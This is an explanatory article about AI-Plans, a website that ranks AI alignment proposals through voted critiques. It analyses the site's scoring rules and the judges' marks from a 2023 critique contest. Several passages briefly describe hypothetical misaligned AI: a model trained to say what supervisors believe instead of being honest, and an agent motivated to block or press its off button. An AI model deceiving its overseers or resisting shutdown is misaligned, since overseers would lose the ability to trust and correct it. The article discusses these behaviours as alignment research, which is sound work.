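# AI-Plans: a public database for ranking and critiquing AI alignment plans

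## What AI-Plans is and what it counts as a plan

AI-Plans is a website that collects proposals for making artificial intelligence safe and invites anyone to argue about them. Kabir Kumar founded it in 2023. Each proposal has its own entry, called a plan, where users post critiques, which are short arguments labeled "strength" or "vulnerability". Users vote on the critiques, and the votes determine the plan's ranking.

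The proposals concern alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Most of the difficulty comes from these more capable systems. People can check and correct a weak system's work, but when a system outperforms its supervisors, they may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. A method that worked on earlier systems can then fail without anyone noticing. The announcement of a research programme that AI-Plans ran in 2025, *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, describes the hard part of alignment as finding methods with strong evidence that they will still work on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

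### The problem and the three stages

Kumar announced the site under the name Iknownothing on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. In the launch post, AI-Plans wrote that alignment plans were "spread all over the place", and that a layperson could not easily find out what the current plan for making AI safe was, or what was wrong with it. In a shorter summary, AI-Plans wrote that newcomers to the field struggled to see who was working on what and what each plan assumed. *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of research agendas, opens with a similar remark that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, or of which projects people had abandoned.

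Kumar planned to introduce his remedy in three stages. Stage 1 was a compendium of most or all existing plans and the criticisms against them, open to contributions. Stage 2 would add voting on the criticisms and use the votes to rank the plans. In Stage 3, the site would pay monthly cash prizes to the user with the most karma, the user whose karma had risen most, and whoever wrote the plan with the highest bounty. Users earn karma from votes on their critiques, and a plan's bounty would rise as its criticism points fell. The launch post gave Stage 1 another week, Stage 2 about fifteen days and Stage 3 two months.

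In its first funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, AI-Plans said it was adding up to 1,000 plans. The team was then adding about five a day, so 1,000 would have taken more than six months.

In one unfinished feature of Stage 1, an author would pick the criticisms they could answer and submit a new version of the plan quoting them. The site would automatically attach all the other criticisms to the new version, on the theory that the author had no solution to them. This design suggests that Kumar thought of a plan as having an author who wants to improve it and can answer a criticism by rewriting the plan.

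The site also depends on having visitors. Austin Chen, who gave out grants through Manifund, declined to fund the first proposal because sites of this kind face a cold-start problem, in which few people contribute to a platform that few people use. Chen suggested that Kumar write criticisms of individual plans and post them on an existing forum. Kumar replied that four alignment researchers had shown interest after less than a week of outreach, and that one of them was already posting plans.

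AI-Plans launched before August 2023, though the exact day is uncertain. That August it held its first Critique-a-Thon, a timed contest in which participants write critiques and judges mark them for prizes. It later pointed entrants to the winning critiques from August and September. Before announcing the first contest, Kumar reported on Manifund that Kristen Carlson, an alignment researcher, liked the site and had found several papers through it.

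### How many plans

The published plan counts differ. In an undated proposal asking for $10,000, AI-Plans said it had "over 180" plans. The proposal mentions two past contests and an upcoming one, which places it in autumn 2023. The following January, AI-Plans (2024) reported "100+" plans and "150+" critiques.

The later figure, more than 100 plans, is lower than the earlier one of 180. Both could be accurate, since 180 is more than 100, but funding applicants don't usually round down that far. The team may have deleted entries, since the launch post had promised a filter for spam and duplicates, or one of the two proposals may have been written carelessly. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the thousand. Critiques were also few. The 150 critiques average one and a half per plan across 100 plans and less than one across 180, so many plans must have had a single critique or none.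 Chen was not put off a second time and approved the January proposal, citing the team's progress since the first.

Two more figures come from *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, Kumar's running page of brief notes on LessWrong. One undated note lists "Review of 108 ai alignment plans" among possible tasks for the day. In another, apparently from mid-2025, Kumar claims to have read more than 120 plans. Neither figure is a count of the database's entries, though both would be consistent with a total of a little over a hundred.

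The January 2024 figure is the last dated count, though Kumar's notes continue to at least September 2026. In one undated note, Kumar was still trying to build a peer review platform for alignment research, and in another, AI-Plans was making courses for lawyers. Kumar doesn't give the number of plans on the site in either note or make clear whether it was still taking new ones.

### Eight entries from December 2023

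After the third Critique-a-Thon, AI-Plans published critiques of eight documents. Contestants chose the documents themselves, so the eight are not a random sample, but they show what people on the site were willing to treat as a plan.

Two of the eight are strategies. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes running powerful AI only on hardware and software mathematically proven to meet stated safety requirements. Its subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's. *Cyborgism* (2023), by the LessWrong users NicholasKees and janus, proposes that alignment researchers use language models as extensions of their own thinking. This would speed up the research while a human steers throughout, instead of handing it over to autonomous systems.

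Another two are closer to agendas, in that each opens a line of research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI's Superalignment team used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a large model as a stand-in for superhuman AI. The small model labels the training data, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those labels to see whether it learns the intended task or copies the mistakes. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, simulates groups whose members follow rules, some important and some "silly", meaning that breaking them does no direct harm. The silly rules are useful because they give members frequent and easily obtained evidence of whether the group enforces its rules at all. Calling this paper an agenda is generous, since it reports a finding, and the contestant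 Sanyer valued it mostly as a framework for other people's simulations.

The remaining four are single techniques. Three of them modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a numerical reward, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with higher rewards.

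*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaces much of the human comparison with an AI's judgements, based on a written list of principles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), from DeepMind, replaces the numerical reward with a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time over any rival way.

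The third variation, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, also from DeepMind, is the most technical of the eight. It considers training that maximises the average of some function Ψ(p), minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, where p is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to an alternative. RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model, both correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. If people in the training data always prefer one answer to another, the gain from that single comparison can outweigh the penalty, and the model overfits. The paper's own method, IPO, sets Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still limits drift. Lorenzo Venieri, who wrote the critique of this paper, added that RLHF suffers less from the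 problem than DPO does, because its reward model fits the comparisons imperfectly.

The fourth technique, from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) by researchers at DeepMind and Oxford, changes what an AI agent gets credit for. The designer maps the causal routes from the agent's actions to its reward and excludes those that pass through things the agent should not manipulate. The contestant Alvin gave the example of an off button. An agent rewarded for finishing a task has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and an agent given a large reward for being switched off has a reason to press it. If the route through the button doesn't count, the agent has no reason to do either. Alvin doubted that anyone knew how to train an agent to ignore the button this way.

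### Which of these is a plan?

In the ordinary sense, a plan has a goal and steps to reach it from the present. *Provably Safe Systems* comes nearest, since it describes how powerful AI would be safe and what people would have to build to get there. *Cyborgism* also has steps, but they lead to faster research, and finding the solution is left to that research. The other six are parts that somebody might use in a plan.

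Momom2 and AIPanic, contestants who entered as a pair, wrote that OpenAI's paper "should not be taken as a solution to an alignment problem" but as a case for more research. Similarly, they thought Constitutional AI offered incremental improvements on present-day risks. Another contestant, Tetraspace, pointed out that OpenAI's researchers had listed the assumptions under which their method could form part of an alignment plan. Later catalogues of the field tend to sort by agenda instead. For instance, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists Constitutional AI as one technique within an agenda called "model specs and constitutions".

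Calling a document a plan affects how it is judged, because contestants had to label whatever made it useful as a solution for alignment as a strength, and whatever did the opposite as a vulnerability. IPO, for example, only fixes an overfitting problem. Critics could say that nearly any single technique doesn't deal with deception, and they would usually be right. That is a serious objection to a strategy, but it may not be an objection to a component if another component is supposed to deal with deception.

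In the comments under the launch post, Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, liked the idea of the site but warned Kumar against building it around categories that might not be right. Ruby wrote that much research is narrower than a plan and might instead be useful to some larger plan. Ruby added that many objections take the form "you assume X, but it's not clear X is true", and that the proper response is to investigate X rather than revise the plan to avoid the assumption. As a test, Ruby suggested trying to fit a published series of debates from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, into the site's format.

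Tetraspace's critique of the OpenAI paper supports Ruby's point about assumptions. Suppose a supervisor trains a model to be honest. Wherever the supervisor can check the answers, an honest model and a model that says whatever the supervisor would believe will give the same answers, so training cannot separate them. Tetraspace pointed out that OpenAI's method therefore needs a further assumption, that deception always takes more training pressure to bring out than the corresponding honest ability. That may be true, but only experiments can settle it, not a new version of the paper with the criticism quoted at the top. Still, readers of the compendium benefit from knowing that the method depends on this assumption. Ruby's objection is therefore a stronger argument against having authors revise their plans to climb a ranking than against keeping a public list of problems.

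Ruby also worried that some plans cannot be understood from text alone. One person had told Ruby that a proposal by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, made reasonable sense only after many hours of talking to him. Ruby was not sure that even the report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), a proposal for getting an AI to reveal what it knows, had fully conveyed its ideas, though Ruby put its length at 200 pages. A critic who isn't close to the work would then have trouble saying anything helpful.

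Kumar replied some time after the first contest and called this "a vulnerability in communication". Kumar argued that a serious plan should make clear what it is, which problems it aims to solve and how. If it doesn't, a critic can say so on the site and the author can improve the plan.

This is right about strategies. If a proposal asks laboratories or governments to stake a great deal on it and only the author's colleagues can follow it, outsiders can't check it, which is a real defect. But Ruby was talking about background knowledge more than bad writing. Two hundred pages do not suggest a lack of effort, and the same text can be clear to a specialist and opaque to a newcomer. Ruby suggested that authors list what a reader needs to know before engaging with the proposal, and expected some of those lists to be long. Kumar's rule makes the author wholly responsible for being understood,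 so a reader without the background can record their own confusion as a vulnerability in the plan. It would then count against the plan's score like any other vulnerability, though it has no bearing on whether the method works.

Kumar's reply did not address the point about narrow research. Kumar later wrote that, of the 120 or more plans they had read, "the vast majority don't even try to solve the hard part of alignment". Kumar meant this as a criticism of the field, and it may be a fair one. But counting narrow papers like the one on IPO as plans will produce the same result, however well or badly the field is doing.

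## How votes on critiques become a ranking of plans

Users of AI-Plans vote only on critiques, and the site ranks each plan by combining its critiques' scores. Kumar chose this method believing that critiques are easier to judge than plans.

The fullest account of the voting comes from Iknownothing (2023), in *An overview of the points system*, a short draft that Kumar posted in June 2023 to ask for advice. In the draft, a user's karma multiplies their vote, and an upvote and a downvote from the same user have equal and opposite values. If a vote is worth one point before the multiplication, which Kumar didn't specify, then:

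score of a critique = total karma of its upvoters − total karma of its downvoters

An upvote from a user with 50 karma and a downvote from a user with 20 would leave the critique on 30 points.

### Two rules for adding up critiques

The first design had criticisms but no strengths. Kumar planned to add up the scores of a plan's criticisms and put the plan with the smallest total at the top:

criticism total = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

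Kumar had dropped this rule by the time of the late reply to Ruby, after the first Critique-a-Thon. The site now accepted strengths as well, and the plan with the highest score came first:

plan score = (sum of strength scores) − (sum of vulnerability scores)

In January 2024, AI-Plans described this as the rule on the live site and added that new plans always started at the top.

An invented example shows how much the change matters. Plan A has had a lot of attention, plan B has had none, and plan C has one strength and one vulnerability.

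| Plan | Strengths | Vulnerabilities | Criticism total | Plan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 24 (third) | +6 (first) |
| B | none | none | 0 (first) | 0 (second) |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 (second) | −1 (third) |

Under the criticism total, the order is B, C, A. Plan A comes last mainly because people examined it and the total ignores any strengths they found. The plan score gives the order A, B, C. In the autumn 2023 funding proposal, AI-Plans described the list as running from plans with "the best strengths and least vulnerabilities" down to those with the most vulnerabilities. Plan A has the most of both, so that description doesn't settle its rank, which depends on the formula.

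### Where the plan score misleads

Plan B still ranks above plan C, although nobody has examined B. A score of 0 can mean that a plan's strengths and vulnerabilities cancel out or that nobody has examined it, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Starting new plans at the top makes this worse. A score of 0 would not by itself put B above A, so either the site placed new plans separately or most of the older plans had scores of zero or less. The second explanation is plausible, since a forum user who looked at the site, apparently in 2025, found only one plan above zero. On such a list, a plan with no critiques would rank second or tie for second.

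Showing new plans first helps critics find them, but people looking for the best plan use the same list. In its first funding proposal, AI-Plans warned that somebody "with more money than caution" might see a promising plan at the top and spend heavily on using it to build a superintelligence. A separate list of plans in need of critiques would have helped critics find them without recommending them to anyone else.

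The score also depends on how critics divide up their arguments. Suppose C's critics post its one flaw as three separate critiques, in different words, and the same people upvote all three. Each is worth 6, so C's vulnerabilities rise from 6 to 18 and its score falls from −1 to −13, though nobody has found a new flaw. If supporters instead post C's strength three times in the same way, and the flaw is posted only once, its strengths total 15 and its score rises to +9, ahead of A.

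Voters could downvote the copies if they noticed them, but AI-Plans gave people a reason to post them. In the first stage of the December 2023 Critique-a-Thon, it offered $100, $60 and $40 to the people who added the most critiques. Every critique counted equally unless voters had pushed it below zero, so three thin critiques would count for three times as much as one thorough one.

Downvoting a vulnerability can raise a plan's score. A vulnerability voted below zero has a negative score, and subtracting a negative number adds points to the plan. If somebody posts a silly vulnerability on plan B and it falls to −10, B's score rises to +10 and B takes first place. Under Kumar's draft, the person who posted it could lose karma, but the plan would keep the points. Counting such critiques as zero would solve the problem, but Kumar didn't mention this.

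Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscience researcher who later advised AI-Plans, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Iknownothing's draft. He argued that an excellent critique of a minor flaw will and should get upvotes, but the plan shouldn't lose that many points for it. Kumar later added strengths, but this didn't answer the objection, because voters still had to use the same vote to show that a critique was well argued and that it mattered.

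The reverse case is more dangerous. Plan A's 24 points of vulnerabilities could all belong to one flaw that makes the plan useless, and A would still come first. Alvin's doubt that anyone knew how to train an agent to ignore its off button is a realistic example. If Alvin is right, the benefit of *Path-Specific Objectives* is worth little until somebody solves the training problem. Subtraction still counts the full benefit and only takes off the points the objection received. A second vote, on how much of the plan would survive if the critique were correct, would at least have collected the missing information.

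With an average of at most about one and a half critiques per plan, a few votes could also decide the order. In Kumar's draft, a newcomer who passed a short quiz would have 5 karma. If one such newcomer upvoted C's strength, C's score would rise from −1 to +4, past B's. A second newcomer's upvote would raise it to +9, past A's. A single upvote from a researcher with 50 karma would instead raise it from −1 to +49.

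### Whose votes count for more

Ruby saw a chicken-and-egg problem in the voting. Votes might push the better criticisms to the top, but only if the site began with voters who had good judgement. Karma makes those first voters even more important, because they decide whose votes will count for more later. If their judgement is poor, people who share it will gain influence.

Kumar's draft dealt with this partly by giving researchers a head start. Users could link an account on a research site such as the Alignment Forum, and once a moderator had confirmed their identity and alignment work, they would start with perhaps 50 to 100 karma. Anyone else could take the timed quiz once and earn 5 karma by passing. Kumar meant the head start to be small because people who are good at AI research may not be good at making or judging criticisms. AI-Plans likewise promised researchers a "slightly weighted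 vote" in its short summary. But if karma multiplies votes, the weighting would not be slight, because a researcher's vote would count as much as those of 10 to 20 people who had passed the quiz.

After that, karma would depend on votes. Kumar wrote that xN points of upvotes would raise a critic's karma by N, and xN points of downvotes would lower it by N, though never below 0. How fast karma grows therefore depends on x, which Kumar did not specify. Suppose a researcher with 100 karma upvotes a newcomer's critique. If x is 100, the newcomer gains 1 karma. If x is 1, the newcomer gains 100 and becomes at least as influential as the researcher. Kumar also wrote that users could begin with "A*B" points but did not define A or B. If A*B were 0, a new user's vote would have no weight until they passed the quiz or earned karma some other way.

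This draft is the closest AI-Plans seems to have come to publishing a formula for karma. In January 2024, AI-Plans wrote that votes from "more upvoted and less downvoted" users had more weight, but didn't say how much more.

Zoltan Foris, who had designed and run a similar system, doubted that karma would identify good critics, because people upvote more readily than they downvote. Someone who posted many poor critiques would gain a little karma from each and end up as a "superstar". Kumar agreed that this would defeat the point of the system.

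Foris proposed discounting upvotes on the worse half of critiques. If there were 800 critiques, the critique ranked r from the bottom would have its upvote points multiplied by r/400, for r up to 400. In Foris's example, the worst critique has 10 points of upvotes and 15 of downvotes, so its score would drop from −5 to about −15.

The discount would stop poor critics from building up karma, but it would also punish some decent ones, because it grades critiques against each other. It would apply to the bottom half even if all 800 critiques were good. If the 100th critique from the bottom received 10 points of upvotes and 5 of downvotes, its upvotes would be multiplied by a quarter, giving 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The critic would lose karma even though voters liked the critique on balance.

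Foris also suggested taking some karma every month from users who had a lot of it, unless they kept critiquing and voting. Kumar found this interesting, and the team had already discussed letting old karma expire or letting users spend it on stronger votes. Either change would have addressed part of Ruby's worry by reducing the lasting advantage of early users, but Kumar didn't commit to either in that exchange.

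### Guarding against vote rings

Because votes bring karma and karma strengthens votes, two users can gain a lot by upvoting each other. Say x is 10, both start with 100 karma, and each upvotes a new critique by the other. After one exchange they have about 110 each, so their next votes count for more. After seven exchanges they have about 200 each, even if no one else has read their critiques.

Kumar described two planned defences in the launch post. Users could not vote on their own critiques, and the site would check how closely pairs of users' votes on each other's work were correlated. A perfect or nearly perfect correlation could lead to action. Another version would reduce the weight of the two users' votes on each other once the correlation passed a threshold. Kumar warned that this might be "really complicated to code".

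On a small site, the check would also catch honest people. If two strangers each upvote four out of every five critiques they read, and each has voted on three of the other's, all six votes will be upvotes about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Two experts who respect each other's work would produce the same pattern more often, and the site most needs their votes. Unlike an automatic penalty, a moderator who read the critiques could probably distinguish friends from a voting ring.

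### Steering critics with the bounty

The bounty was supposed to send critics to plans with little criticism, but AI-Plans described it in two incompatible ways. In the launch post, the bounty was inversely proportional to the criticism total. In the first funding proposal, new plans would start with a bounty of 0, and critics would earn the most points on plans with low bounties.

Both versions encourage people to criticise new plans, but criticism moves the bounty in opposite directions. The launch version also divides by zero when a plan has no criticism. The other version avoids this, but it doesn't fit the launch post's prize for the plan with the highest bounty, because that could be one of the most heavily criticised plans on the site. The funding proposal offered the prize to the highest-ranking plan instead.

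Iknownothing's draft doesn't use the word "bounty" but has a bonus that would do a similar job:

m = number of plans ÷ the plan's rank

Each upvote on a criticism would add m points on top of the voter's own. With 100 plans, m is 100 for the top-ranked plan, 10 for the plan ranked 10th, and 1 for the plan ranked last.

These bonuses are large next to the karma weights. An upvote from someone with 5 karma would add 105 points to a criticism of the top plan and 6 to a criticism of the bottom one. An upvote from a researcher with 50 karma would add only 51 at the bottom. A criticism's points feed into the plan's total, so the same flaw counts far more against a leading plan than against a low-ranked one. A plan's total would then depend on its rank when people voted. Giving the critic the bonus as karma, instead of including it in the plan's total, would have kept the incentive without this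 distortion.

The bonus would also have needed to change once the site accepted strengths. If it had applied to strengths in the same way, each upvote on one of the leading plan's strengths would have added 100 points to that plan and helped keep it in the lead.

### New versions of a plan

The only other way to change a plan's position is to rewrite the plan. Under the launch design, criticisms the author didn't claim to have answered would carry over to the new version. In January 2024, AI-Plans said that authors, and anyone who had posted a plan on an author's behalf, could already select critiques and create a new version.

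So the author decides which criticisms they have answered. If C's author selects its one vulnerability and C's strength carries over, the new version starts at +5 instead of −1, even if the answer is poor. Critics can post the objection again, but they have to notice the new version and collect new votes. AI-Plans didn't explain whether the original critic had any say, whether old votes carried over with the unanswered critiques, or whether a new version went to the top of the list as a new plan would. If new versions did go to the top, an author could return to first place by revising often.

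Carrying over the rest has the opposite fault, because the site would attach a criticism to the new version even if the author had left it unanswered because it was mistaken. Ruby predicted that many authors would find the criticisms annoying and irrelevant, and might not want to be ranked at all. These authors are unlikely to write new versions, so their plans would keep the score the first few critics gave them.

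### What AI-Plans is known to have built

According to AI-Plans, by January 2024 the live site had karma-weighted voting, the plan score, new versions, and badges and a leaderboard for users. The team was still working on "sub critiques", which, judging by the name, would let users critique other critiques.

The bounty, the rank bonus, the quiz, the researchers' head start and the correlation checks are known only as proposals from 2023. The team probably did ban people from voting for their own critiques, since the ban appeared in both the launch post and the June draft and is simple to program, but AI-Plans didn't mention it in the January description.

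Visitors to the site could not easily settle such questions. One LessWrong user could not find out how AI-Plans worked, who moderated it, or how it ranked plans, and suggested putting the answers on the site. Kumar replied that new writers were going to update the "About Us" section, and linked to some outdated material in the project's newsletter and an internal team document. Even a reader who could see every vote on a plan's critiques could not have calculated its score without the karma weights.

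## What expert judges made of the critiques

Ranking plans through critiques works only if people can judge critiques well. In the January 2024 funding proposal, *AI-Plans.com*, the team argued that writing a critique is easier than developing a plan, and that voting on a critique is easier still. The ranking needs a slightly different premise, that people can judge a critique more easily and reliably than the plan it criticises, because otherwise they could vote on the plans directly.

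Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, relied on a similar idea when he claimed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier" than producing it. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that this might be true, but that evaluating alignment research is difficult at present. While promoting the site, Kumar met the stronger objection that nobody can judge a plan because nobody can test it. Critiques partly get around this problem, because a reader can often check whether a method depends on an assumption without running the method. It is harder to tell whether the assumption is a fatal weakness.

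Experts judged the critiques in the 2023 Critique-a-Thons, and AI-Plans published the judges' marks for the third contest. If critiques are easy to judge, experts should mostly agree, so the marks provide some evidence for or against that idea. Experts could agree and still be wrong, but wide disagreement would count against it.

### How the contests worked

The first contest ran from 1 to 10 August 2023. Kumar described the steps in a comment on the *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $500 Prize Fund Proposal*. Contestants spent two days listing ways that alignment plans could go wrong. Over the next two days, each contestant picked a few plans, labelled up to five vulnerabilities in each, and gave evidence from the plan and a percentage confidence for each label. They then debated in pairs for four days, with one partner defending the vulnerabilities and the other questioning them. Partners swapped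 sides after the first day and later changed partners. In the last two days they checked each other's reasoning for faulty logic and missing evidence, and then the critiques went to the judges.

Arguing both sides is a sensible exercise, since a critic who has spent a day defending a plan is less likely to submit an objection with an easy answer. The opening checklist may have done some harm. In December, two contestants began their critiques of DeepMind's Nash learning paper with the same sentence about inaccurate reward functions, probably copied from such a list. A checklist gives newcomers points to make, but those points often apply to many other plans.

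At least 20 people joined the first contest and wrote more than 40 critiques for a prize fund of $500, with $200 for first place. When Kumar appealed on LessWrong for more judges after the event, 11 final critiques still needed judging. Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Aishwarya G, who taught courses on AI governance, had already helped, along with some independent researchers. Kumar had earlier suggested that extra money might be better spent on judges than on bigger prizes.

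The second contest, in September, had a prize fund of $1,000 and accepted strengths as well as vulnerabilities. In the autumn 2023 proposal, also called *AI-Plans.com*, the team counted more than 70 entries.

In the announcement of the first contest, *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon*, Kumar listed five criteria for judges: accuracy, precision, communication, evidence and novelty. "Accuracy" meant that the critique represented the plan correctly. None of the criteria covered how much a flaw mattered, so a clear, original and well-supported critique of a trivial flaw could have earned full marks. Seth Herd had pointed out in June that votes on the site have a similar weakness.

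The December contest was shorter. According to *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, contestants could add critiques to the site until 16 December and then had two days to debate them in pairs and write up the result. The prizes for the best write-ups were $400, $250 and $150. A previous contestant recommended the event partly because engagement had been "very low" last time, which they thought made it easy money for anyone with a few hours to spare.

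### The December marks

AI-Plans removed the critics' names before sending the critiques to five judges:

- Nate Soares, president of MIRI
- Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind
- Peter S. Park
- Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the AI unit at EffiSciences
- an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory

Park and Segerie also advised AI-Plans. The team had announced that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would judge communication, but the results include no marks from him.

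Most judges gave each critique one mark out of 10 for accuracy and another for communication. Soares gave a single mark. AI-Plans published 15 critiques, and these seven include the six with the highest means:

| Critique | Ramana Kumar | Park | Segerie | Anonymous | Soares | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri on IPO | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5, 9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| NicholasKees and janus on *Cyborgism* | – | 9.5, 9 | 7, 4 | – | 5 | 6.9 |
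| Alvin on *Path-Specific Objectives* (second critique) | 8.5, 8 | 9, 6 | – | – | 2 | 6.7 |
| Alvin on *Path-Specific Objectives* (first critique) | 8, 6 | 8, 8 | – | – | 2 | 6.4 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic on weak-to-strong generalization | 9, 9 | – | 7, 7 | 4, 6 | 2 | 6.286 |
| Venieri on Constitutional AI | – | 6, 5 | 6.5, 7 | – | – | 6.125 |
| Alvin on *Provably Safe Systems* | – | – | 8.5, 8 | – | 0 | 5.5 |

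Lorenzo Venieri won with a mean of 7.5, which is the plain average of nine marks:

(9 + 9 + 8.5 + 9 + 8 + 5 + 5 + 9 + 5) ÷ 9 = 67.5 ÷ 9 = 7.5

This method gives Soares half the weight of a judge who gave two marks. It also makes a critique's mean depend heavily on who marked it, because some judges were much stricter than others. Ramana Kumar's marks average 7.9, Park's 7.1, Segerie's 5.4, the anonymous judge's 4.8 and Soares's 2.5. Soares marked 14 of the 15 critiques and never gave more than 5, while Ramana Kumar marked only five critiques and the anonymous judge three.

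Soares marked every critique except Venieri's on Constitutional AI. A 2, the mark Soares gave most often, would have lowered its mean from 6.125 to 5.3.

### Second and third place

AI-Plans gave third place to Momom2 and AIPanic for "the third highest mean score", 6.286, but by AI-Plans' own figures that score was the fifth highest, behind both of Alvin's critiques of *Path-Specific Objectives*.

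AI-Plans gave no explanation, and the obvious ones don't fit the results. If each person could win only one prize, Alvin would still have taken third place, but Alvin won nothing. Ranking contestants by the average score of all their critiques would also have put Alvin ahead of Momom2 and AIPanic. Too few marks can't be the reason either, because each of Alvin's critiques had five, as many as the critique in second place.

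There is a reasonable case for the result, though, if the strictness of the judges is taken into account. Alvin's two critiques went to the two most generous judges, and Momom2 and AIPanic's went to only one of those two. If each judge had given their own average mark, Alvin's better critique would have had a mean of about 6.5, and Momom2 and AIPanic's about 5.6. They received 6.7 and 6.3, so Momom2 and AIPanic's beat its expected mark by more. But AI-Plans didn't mention adjusting for strictness, and the most likely explanation may be that somebody made a mistake.

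Second place is also odd because AI-Plans credited the critique of *Cyborgism* to NicholasKees and janus, who had written the proposal. Either they won $250 for criticising their own work, or AI-Plans mistakenly named the proposal's authors instead of the critic.

The contest had no announced rule against self-criticism, and the judges couldn't have noticed it because they didn't see the names. Park called the critique "very comprehensive" and gave it 9.5 for accuracy, the highest mark in the contest. If the authors wrote it, that would fit Ruby's view that people close to a piece of work are best placed to criticise it. They would also have had a reason to choose flaws that didn't invalidate the proposal.

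### Two critiques that divided the judges

Momom2 and AIPanic wrote about OpenAI's experiment in which a small model's imperfect labels train a larger one. They liked the paper's modest claims and thought the set-up gave researchers a practical way to discard weak ideas. But they objected that chess, one of the tests, was too narrow to be relevant, and that the models had probably seen some of the test material in training. They also objected that one of OpenAI's improvements to the method assumed that a teacher's intention is easier to learn than its particular mistakes, and that further progress might be much harder than the early gains.

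Ramana Kumar gave this critique 9 for accuracy and 9 for communication. Segerie gave it 7 and 7 and agreed with the analysis apart from minor points. The anonymous judge gave it 4 and 6 and found it "far too pessimistic", because the critics had undervalued the good news that the large model had not simply copied the small model's errors. Soares gave it 2 and thought the critics were wrong about chess, but mainly wanted them to ask which of the hard problems the method might help with and how it would apply to "notkilleveryoneism", a blunt name for work to stop AI from killing everyone.

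The two low marks therefore had different causes. A revision that gave OpenAI more credit might have satisfied the anonymous judge but not Soares.

Soares preferred Tetraspace's critique of the same paper, which argued that training might produce a model that flatters its supervisor instead of an honest one. Soares gave it 3 because it at least attempted "the deeper stuff". The other three judges scored it below Momom2 and AIPanic's. Segerie found it unclear, and the anonymous judge thought it used the wrong concepts and should have asked which behaviours result from the largest share of a neural network's possible settings, since training is more likely to arrive at those. To decide whether the critique was right, a voter would need a view on this dispute about how neural networks learn.

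The gap was wider for Alvin's critique of *Provably Safe Systems*, the proposal to run powerful AI only on systems with mathematical proofs of safety. Alvin argued that a proof applies to a simplified model of the world, which can differ from the real world. Alvin's example was Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts. A proof about the software alone would not cover this. Alvin added that a superintelligence might exploit the estimates behind a proof, and that a proof covering many actions in a complicated environment could be too long to compute.

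Alvin also acknowledged that proofs hold when their assumptions do, and that designers could keep an AI inside a controlled digital environment where those assumptions are more likely to hold. Alvin concluded that complete proofs were probably infeasible in complex settings but that proofs of "sufficient safety" might be possible.

Segerie gave the critique 8.5 and 8, calling it good but not technical enough. Soares gave it 0 "at a glance". Soares thought the correct critique was that nobody can state a property of a capable AI program that, if proved, would convince us the program is safe. If that is right, the gap between proofs and the world is a secondary problem, because even a perfect proof would prove the wrong property. Alvin's objections could still all be true, so Soares's 0 makes much more sense as a judgement that Alvin had missed the main flaw than as a mark for accuracy as AI-Plans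 had defined it.

Park didn't mark this critique because Max Tegmark, one of the proposal's authors, was Park's postdoctoral mentor. Park also declined to mark a critique that cited a paper Park had co-written. Both decisions were proper, but they removed a judge who knew the subject well. In a small field, other experts will often have similar conflicts of interest.

### Importance and accuracy

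Soares used much the same standard throughout. Soares gave Venieri's winning critique a 5, calling it a "fine myopic summary" that barely addressed the dangers Soares cared about. For *Path-Specific Objectives*, Soares wanted critics either to find clever holes in the method, as MIRI had done with earlier proposals, or to show by argument that there were none. Either would be a research result, and hardly easier to produce than many of the documents that AI-Plans counted as plans.

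Anyone using the ranking to choose a plan needs to know whether a flaw is fatal, and Soares was the judge who asked this most consistently. This standard may be too demanding for a three-day contest. It also requires judges to have some idea of a plan's main flaw before they can decide whether a critique has found it. That means judging the plan itself, which voting on critiques was supposed to avoid.

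Judges should find it easier to agree on accuracy, and to some extent they did. Leaving out Soares, 11 critiques have accuracy marks from at least two judges, and on eight of them the marks are within 2.5 points of each other. The winning critique is one of the exceptions. Ramana Kumar gave it 9 for accuracy, but the anonymous judge gave it 5 and said it contained several false or unsupported claims alongside much useful information.

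Judges could also overlook plain errors. A contestant called TheAntithesis criticised DeepMind's method of looking for a Nash equilibrium, and wrote that some games, such as Hawk-Dove, have no equilibrium. Hawk-Dove does have equilibria. In one, the first player fights and the second backs down, and neither would gain by changing alone.

TheAntithesis also warned that the equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But the players in DeepMind's method are two competing ways of answering, each trying to produce the answers that people prefer, so a Prisoner's Dilemma among the people using the AI is a different game.

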